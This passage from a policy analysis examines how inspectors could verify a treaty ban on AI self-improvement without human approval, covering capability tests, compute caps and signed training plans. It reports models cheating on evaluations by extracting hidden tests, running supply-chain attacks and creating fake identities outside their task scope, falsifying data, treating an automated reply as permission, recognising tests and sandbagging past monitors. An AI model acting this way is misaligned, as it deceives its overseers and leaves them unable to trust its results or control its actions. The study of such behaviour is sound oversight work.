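| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours on one H100 | Share of the gap closed between the raw model and a fine-tuned reference version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among a set of strong solutions |

PostTrainBench Lite comes closest to the red line, because the tested model has to improve another model by choosing the data and training method and running the training. The tested model gets full marks if the model it trains matches the reference version, and none if the raw model doesn't improve. A second AI system checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a score of zero if it finds any.

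GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems (78 per cent). With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63 to 88 per cent, assuming they were a random sample of the faults that researchers encounter. OpenAI judged this result to be below its threshold for High self-improvement ability, the level beneath Critical on its scale.

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT. The best human solution cuts training time by 72 per cent. OpenAI cautions that success at this scale doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate a frontier training run.

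OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eleven weeks later. According to the card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold. If a treaty had set its limit at that level, inspectors would have had less than three months between a model that passed and one that failed.

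All five tests give the model a goal and a way to measure progress towards it. A human researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could carry out the whole research process unaided. Developers also estimate how much of their research is already led by AI, but these estimates measure use rather than ability.

Inspectors would also have to keep replacing the tests. OpenAI retired one test of self-improvement because models were reaching the top of its range. It dropped another after finding that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so every model would have looked weaker than it was.

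### One model on both sides of a threshold

METR, a non-profit research group, tries to express a model's ability as a single number. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds in half its attempts, called its 50 per cent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model can run.

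When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored attempts to cheat.

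| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Under a treaty that required special approval for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would need approval if inspectors counted cheating as success or excluded those attempts, but not if they counted it as failure. None of these rules is clearly right, because when a model cheats on a task, inspectors don't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as either a success or a failure assumes an answer. Excluding it removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval under that rule extends to 11,400 hours,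 or more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend in AI progress, and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. This is a reasonable judgement, but a rival government might not accept a finding based partly on the developer's own test scores.

The measurement used to be more precise. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range was about five times the bottom, compared with eight times for GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule and nearly 900 times with the cheating left out.

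Other evaluators have the same problem. AISI counts a model as cheating when it pursues a task's goal through out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden actions. Every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. Inspectors would therefore have to check how a model reached each answer as well as whether the answer was correct.

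### What 1,000 clean tests prove

The formula for sampling chips also applies to behaviour. A model that breaks a rule in a fraction p of its uses passes n independent tests with probability (1−p)^n. The highest rate that inspectors can't exclude with 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. After 1,000 tests without a violation, the upper bound is 0.3 per cent. A model that broke the rule at that rate, or 3,000 times in a million uses, would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

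Inspectors would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one violation in a million uses. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so three million runs of that length would cost about $500 million. Shorter tests are much cheaper, but an AI system would probably need a long series of actions to train a successor. A developer could tolerate a few rude replies per million conversations, but a single unapproved successor might defeat the purpose of the treaty.

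The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If they aren't, the estimate can be far too low. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 1,700 in a million. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. Inspectors who saw only the second set of runs would have put the rate below 150 in a million.

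AISI found a similar effect when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the scope of its task. It placed the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. It also created fake identities to deceive the software's developers.

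OpenAI's system card reports this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention the internet. When they more explicitly ruled it out, the number fell to 2 of 500, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1.3 per cent on the true rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports figures that AISI published later in September: 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Neither account explains why AISI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is more than twice the system card's. Inspectors would need to agree in advance what counts as a violation and which instructions to use, or they could disagree just as widely about a government's compliance.

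In the result most relevant to a ban on unapproved self-improvement, GPT-6 Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81 per cent of cases, which neither of the older models ever did. It received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A model that behaved like this could ask for a signature before training a successor and go ahead without a human ever seeing the request.

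### When the model recognises the test

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators can search it for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo found such signs in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment (whether its aims match its developer's).

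The figures count only what the model wrote, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI reports even more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi expects future versions to always recognise when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes its approach.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or break the rules because it thinks nothing in the test is real. During AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure that the targets were fake, the test would exaggerate the danger. But a mistaken belief that something is a test can itself be dangerous. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated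 before acting outside their permitted scope.

Treaty inspectors might be particularly easy for a model to recognise. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had run in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

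One response is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI systems, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra continue from there. Another AI system simulated the tools. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

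The simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a flag in the highest category, misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. By the 3/n rule, the rate of flags in that category could still be as high as about 55 in a million. Even in these tests, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original records. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Visible test recognition is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but the models may also have recognised tests without mentioning it.

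### Withheld ability

The main worry in a capability test is sandbagging, which means performing below true ability. A developer might train or instruct a model to do this to keep it under a treaty limit, or a model might do it without being told to.

OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations, and the model did so without being detected by monitoring systems, even those designed specifically to catch sandbagging. OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. This is somewhat reassuring for a company worried about what its model will do by itself, but much less so for treaty inspectors, because a dishonest developer could give the same instruction.

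In 2025 AISI used an auditing game to test ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to find out which. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Further training was more effective, and training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

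Inspectors enforcing a capability limit need to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its low score. They can train the model on correct solutions and use its score afterwards as the official result, without having to prove intent as they would for an accusation of fraud. However, for research problems that no human has solved, there may be no correct solutions to train on.

### What access to the model's internals adds

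Arms inspectors have often been able to settle questions with physical measurements. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they used neutron signatures to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* argues that AI has no equivalent, because a model's weights and code give no external sign of how it will behave.

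The chain of thought gives a partial view of a model's reasoning, and OpenAI finds that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read it. But the chain of thought is becoming less reliable. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, because a model that can control its reasoning may also be able to hide things in it. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

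Inspectors who have the weights can fine-tune the model themselves, as in the sandbagging game. They can also record its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a text. They can train a small program, called a probe, to detect the pattern of activations that accompanies a known behaviour, such as lying. If inspectors found a pattern that appeared when the model recognised a test, they could suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changed. But researchers train probes on behaviour they have deliberately produced, and deception that arose on its own might produce different activations.

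The best evidence on hidden aims comes from an experiment at Anthropic. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its aim was. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data discovered it. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not discover it.

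This is somewhat encouraging for inspectors, but the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data. The data also contained material about the scoring flaws that the model had learned to exploit. The experiment's designers knew that the model had a hidden aim, whereas inspectors who found nothing in a real model would not know whether it had no hidden aim or their methods had missed one.

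AI systems may be able to take over some of this work. In six of the problems in OpenAI's debugging test, the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments, without a hint about what to look for. Its overall score of 78 per cent partly reflects its skill as an auditor. Inspectors who relied on such a model would have to trust it, and a government might reasonably object to an auditor that its rival had built.

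Even a correct finding might not persuade anyone. Help Net Security notes that attempts to explain a network's internal calculations in terms people can understand have not yet produced results that the whole field accepts. Two laboratories can look at the same activations and disagree about what they represent, a problem that the parties to a treaty don't have with neutron readings.

### The case for imperfect tests

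Supporters of testing can accept most of these limits and still argue that tests catch clear violations. By the same formula, a high rate of violations can be found in a small number of runs. GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 12 per cent of runs in the simulation, and at that rate 25 runs have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such attack. At the 0.4 per cent rate under the stricter instructions, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

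Tests also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation run by AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI described the behaviour as new and said that the institute existed to expose such behaviour. Tests can also affect how developers use their own models. OpenAI now requires models of GPT-6 Astra's class to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely.

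The argument from deterrence is that inspections can discourage a developer from cheating even if they aren't certain to detect it. If each inspection had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, four together would have a 76 per cent chance. This calculation assumes that the inspections are independent, but a model that can recognise inspectors or hide an ability from their methods may pass the fourth inspection for the same reason it passed the first. Inspectors could reduce this problem by varying their methods and keeping some secret. Deterrence also works only on the developer, which may not know that its model is misbehaving.

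METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents inside the company, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It believes that a conventional test before release cannot settle whether they have, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

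## Does a verified training run tell inspectors what the model can do?

Training compute predicts ability in general, but too loosely to show what one particular model can do, so inspectors who verify a training run still need to do most of the testing. The prediction also goes out of date as developers learn to train equally able models with less compute. Verifying compute does have an advantage over testing, because a model that recognises a test may hide an ability from inspectors but can't change how much compute its developer used to train it.

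### What scaling laws predict

In many areas of AI, performance on the training objective improves predictably with compute, according to GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Researchers call the relationship a scaling law. For a language model, they usually write it in terms of the loss, or prediction error:

Loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

The floor is the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict every word of a text. If the exponent were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. Developers can fit the curve to small runs and forecast a large run's loss fairly well.

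A treaty would concern particular abilities, such as finding a fault in an experiment, and average loss is a poor measure of any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability, which rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Results on individual tests can depart from this pattern. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A developer that specialised in coding could therefore get more research ability from a run than inspectors would expect from its size.

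*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that training compute accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the most capable models, the paper estimates the share at 80 to 90 per cent, but that figure rests largely on breaking down the scores of two models, the best from the start of the period and the best from the end. The paper also calculates compute from parameters and training tokens alone, which leaves out most reinforcement learning.

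In their results, ten times as much training compute would raise a model's score from 50 to about 69 per cent. But even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If two such models had the same training compute and the less efficient one scored 50 per cent, the other would score about 78 per cent. Inspectors could not tell the two apart from training compute alone, even if they measured it perfectly.

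### The case for using compute anyway

Negotiators can set a limit in FLOP before anyone builds the model, and inspectors can check compliance with the methods described earlier. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing is concentrated, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few companies and countries.

Training is also the easiest stage to control. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A state that later deleted the model might be unable to prove that no copies remained.

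A cap would also affect developers quickly. The compute used for the largest runs has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. They estimate that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms and data would add about 0.3 units a year, though it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, a cap would roughly halve the pace. In about two years, developers who obeyed it could still match the 0.56-unit jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

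### How quickly a fixed cap goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor g each year, then after t years:

Compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

Suppose training a model takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute needed to match its capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, training an equally capable model two years later would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, training would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

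This changes what inspectors have to look for. Finishing the original run in 42 days takes about 69,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. Two years later, the same run would take about 7,700 chips at the slower rate or 1,900 at the faster one. Both numbers are far below the roughly 50,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart thought a search might find.

Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho put it at 3× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion article from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an overall expectation of 20×.

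| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | FLOP needed after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3× | 1.5 to 64× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1 to 50× | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2 to 50× | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2 to 200× | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 80 per cent intervals and others are wider. After two years at MIRI's rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than GPT-3 did. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a much lower rate, about 1.6× a year for a fixed amount of data and a fixed model size. At that rate, the model would need 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP after two years.

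The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have few models to work with. The choice of method matters too. Ho and colleagues (2025) assume that

Capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training method. With the average k of 0.168, and b rising by 0.297 a year, the yearly saving is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. With k from the Llama 2 family alone it is 4×, and from Llama 3.1 alone it is 20×.

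MIRI instead looked for the model that had used the least compute to reach each level of capability, and measured how fast that minimum fell. This shows how quickly others can catch up with an existing model, which is the relevant rate for a cap meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach. But a single unusually efficient model can greatly change the estimated rate. Epoch AI mentions one result from this kind of analysis that implied a 30,000-fold reduction in the compute needed in a year.

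The drift may also depend on the compute cap itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, in Epoch AI's reading of the results. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, explain most of the gains they could account for. If so, much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from applying these two changes at larger scale, and a cap on compute would slow the drift.

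That would help a treaty, but it rests on experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### What the size of the run leaves out

The total FLOP in a training run doesn't show how the developer used that compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final training run was probably the smaller of the two, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. GPT-5 was still clearly the more capable model, so a compute cap set between the two runs would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the 0.56-unit capability gap between them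 corresponds to a time horizon about eight times as long for GPT-5.

Epoch AI expected this reversal to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more compute than GPT-4.5. But a model's size was already a poor guide to the skills that a self-improvement ban would cover. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

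Inspectors could add reinforcement learning compute to the total, but a FLOP used there may improve a model's abilities more than a FLOP used elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that training a model to reason often yields larger gains than other late-stage training does for the same compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach a given score on some science and mathematics tests.

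Distillation further weakens the link between a model's training record and its ability. A developer trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers or predictions of a strong model (the teacher). These outputs are much more informative training material than ordinary web text. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Inspectors who relied on an accurate record of the student's training would badly underestimate its ability.

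A treaty could require developers to count the teacher's compute as well. That works if the same company trained both models, although negotiators would have to decide how to count the compute of a teacher with 50 students. Counting is harder if the teacher is a foreign company's public chatbot, whose training compute the developer doesn't know. It helps inspectors that distillation mostly reproduces what the teacher can already do, so it does more to let others catch up with the frontier than to advance it.

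The training record also doesn't cover the tools and computation available to the model when it is used. Barnett warns that letting a permitted model think for longer might by itself make it dangerous, in which case inspectors would have to monitor the chips that run it. If the extra thinking took a great deal of computation, only large sites could provide it, and inspectors would probably be monitoring those already.

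### When an AI system finds the better algorithms

So far, human researchers have caused most of the drift. Suppose AI systems doubled the pace of their work, so that the compute needed fell by 3× every six months, or 9× a year. After two years, the 10^26 FLOP model would need only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Many of the research steps, such as reading results, proposing a change and testing it on a small model, would fit under the cap, so an AI system could weaken the limit meant to restrain it without any run exceeding that limit.

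Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself if the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same. For that to happen, progress would have to let AI systems take over more of the research tasks that only humans can do, and let each chip get more done on the tasks already automated. Tadepalli calculates a return for each of these effects. A return of 1 for the second, efficiency, means that doubling the total research effort so far also doubles the research each chip can do.

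If both returns are above 1, each round of progress is more than enough to produce the next, and progress accelerates. If either is below 1, progress eventually slows. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95 per cent interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated by itself in 49 per cent of the simulations.

The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, which is uncertain and also determines how long a cap lasts. Self-improvement produced a self-sustaining acceleration in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth. A cap would therefore go out of date soonest in the cases where self-sustaining acceleration was most likely.

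Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute needed for experiments and for training the next model. If new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, a cap on those runs could limit the acceleration. Epoch AI leans towards thinking these compute bottlenecks will be strong, but sees considerable room for disagreement.

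Nor is there an obvious amount of compute at which to draw the line. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = research gain × share that reaches the next model ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

R would be 2 if the gain were 0.3, two-thirds of it reached the next model, and the hardening rate were 0.1. When R is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation to the next. In Burtsev's model, this can happen at any level of capability, and before anyone notices an acceleration. In the simplest version, extra compute speeds up progress but doesn't change R. The model is theoretical and nobody has measured R, but it gives a reason to doubt that any FLOP figure marks the start of dangerous self-improvement.

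### Can negotiators repair the cap?

Negotiators could lower the cap as algorithms improve, but they would have to guess how fast to lower it. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for algorithmic progress implies that a cap of 10^26 FLOP should fall within a year to somewhere between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Dangerous runs become legal if the cap falls too slowly, while lowering it too quickly bans harmless work and may lead governments to stop supporting the treaty.

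A falling cap also works only while inspectors can find the runs it forbids. A hundred H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can do about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, those 100 chips could train one within a year's run in about four years if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, or in about two and a half years if it falls by a factor of six. It could take longer if progress is slower at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible by the time a single consumer chip was enough.

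Negotiators could slow the drift by limiting experiments as well as final runs. These limits could apply to a lot of computing. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers therefore need some large experiments to find out which ideas work. Compute accounting would also cover the chips used for these, but small experiments would be much harder to detect.

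Barnett would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and suggests that inspectors track the leading researchers and interview them regularly. He thinks this might be practical because relatively few people can advance the most capable AI. But he accepts that it would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research, which the red line is meant to prevent.

A more modest option is to use compute only to decide which models to test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a way to select models for reporting and evaluation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) limits compute to the same role. It calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

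Errors matter less when compute only determines which models get tested, because a harmless model above the threshold merely gets an unnecessary test. Inspectors can therefore set the threshold low. They would still miss an efficient or distilled model below it, so a treaty might also require a test whenever a developer trains on another model's outputs, whatever the size of the run.

### Working backwards from the finished model

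If inspectors have only the finished weights and want to know how the developer produced them, they can count the parameters, but the weights don't record the number of training tokens. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but a model of the same size trained on 8 trillion tokens would have taken only 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Any reinforcement learning would add to these totals.

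Inspectors could try to estimate the compute from the model's test score instead. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that, even if inspectors knew the developer and the release date, the middle 80 per cent of models would range from about 1.6 × 10^24 to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP around a central estimate of 10^25. Sandbagging would also lower the estimate.

Inspectors can learn more about the data. If a model reproduces several pages of an unpublished document, its training data almost certainly included a copy. Inspectors can also test whether the finished model has memorised a particular text, but a negative result proves little, because memorisation fades as training continues.

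Distillation can leave traces too. A student model may output the teacher's name when asked who made it, or repeat the teacher's unusual mistakes. These are grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the web contains a lot of chatbot text and a model pretrained on it in the ordinary way can produce the same outputs. A careful developer can also filter the most obvious traces out of the data. Inspectors have better evidence if the developer fine-tuned an existing model and the inspectors have a copy of the original, because the two models' weights will usually be much closer than those of two models trained separately.

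Inspectors cannot tell from the weights who designed a training run. If a human engineer and an AI system each wrote the same training program and chose the same data, the weights would be identical apart from rounding differences. Inspectors would need evidence from outside the model to find out which of them made the decisions, such as the history of the code and the messages of the people who were supposed to be in charge.

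## Can inspectors verify that a human approved the improvement?

To verify approval, inspectors have to look for records the approver left, such as a signature, an email or the minutes of a meeting, because chip logs and a model's weights won't show it. A developer could fabricate most of these records after an inspector asked for them. The best evidence would be a signature provably obtained before the run began, on a document that specified what the run would do.

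Suppose an AI agent running on model A at a company works out a new training recipe (the mix of data, the settings and the order of the training stages). A manager approves the recipe. The company uses it to train a new model, B, on 50,000 chips for 42 days, and B then starts designing the recipe for its own successor.

### A signed training plan

Existing cryptographic tools would be enough to tie the manager's approval to the run:

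1. The company writes a training plan. It lists the starting checkpoint, code, data, settings and maximum computation, and names every AI system that helped to design the run.
2. The company hashes each file and puts the hashes in the plan.
3. A named official, here the manager, signs the plan with a secret key stored on a small device, much like a bank card. The device needs a PIN and a touch, so software can't sign by itself. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
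4. The company sends the inspectors a hash of the signed plan before the run. Otherwise the manager could sign afterwards and write in an earlier date.
5. The program that allocates chips starts a large job only if the job has a valid signature.
6. After the run, inspectors compare the training record with the plan, replay a sample of steps, and check that the final checkpoint has the same hash as the model in use.

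The signature covers only the run it names, so inspectors still need compute accounting to rule out unsigned runs.

Large runs also rarely go exactly to plan. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in a policy newsletter from early 2026, quotes OpenAI as saying its researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training run for GPT-5.3-Codex. If an AI system proposes a fix on day 20, the new code won't match the hash in the plan. The manager could sign an amendment, or the plan could list permitted changes in advance. If the list is too short, the manager will be signing frequent amendments without reading them, but if it is too long, the signed plan could allow a very different model from the one the manager had in mind.

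For reinforcement learning, the plan can commit only to the tasks, the test environments and the grading program, so the manager approves a procedure without knowing what data it will produce.

### What the signature proves

If all these checks succeed, inspectors know that somebody with the manager's device and PIN authorised this particular run before it began. This would deal with one problem that AISI found in GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. An automated reply can't include a valid signature, as long as the device stays out of the agent's reach.

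The signature doesn't prove that the manager understood the plan. She probably read a summary on a screen, and an AI system may have written it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) compares her position to that of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI's case for building an even more capable one.

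The signature also does not show that the manager was free to refuse. Inspectors could check how often she has refused. If one plan in 20 deserved refusal and she refused every one of them, the chance of 100 approvals in a row would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. An unbroken run of approvals would therefore be suspicious, although a careful company might drop its weak plans before they reached her.

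Inspectors could also arrange for the manager to receive plans with deliberate faults. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a similar proposal, oversight red-teaming, which tests whether a company's oversight systems would catch an AI system told to sabotage research. If the manager signed most of the faulty plans, inspectors would know that her approval meant little. But they would need someone in the company to plant the faults, and that person could warn her.

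A signature may still change how people behave. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. A signature also gives inspectors a named person to interview. But a company could use it to shift blame onto a manager who had no real control over the research. Bodkin and colleagues call this risk a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

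### How much of the work is still human?

The plan in the example has to name the AI systems that helped design the run. At a leading company, AI systems may have contributed to nearly every part of the design.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution has gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But a count of lines doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

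Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

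"Leads" means AL4. In the definition Bodkin and colleagues quote, the AI system completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". By definition, a human has approved everything in the 26 per cent, so a ban on improvement without human approval would allow all of it. The share could rise to 100 per cent without a violation. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the human to understand the work.

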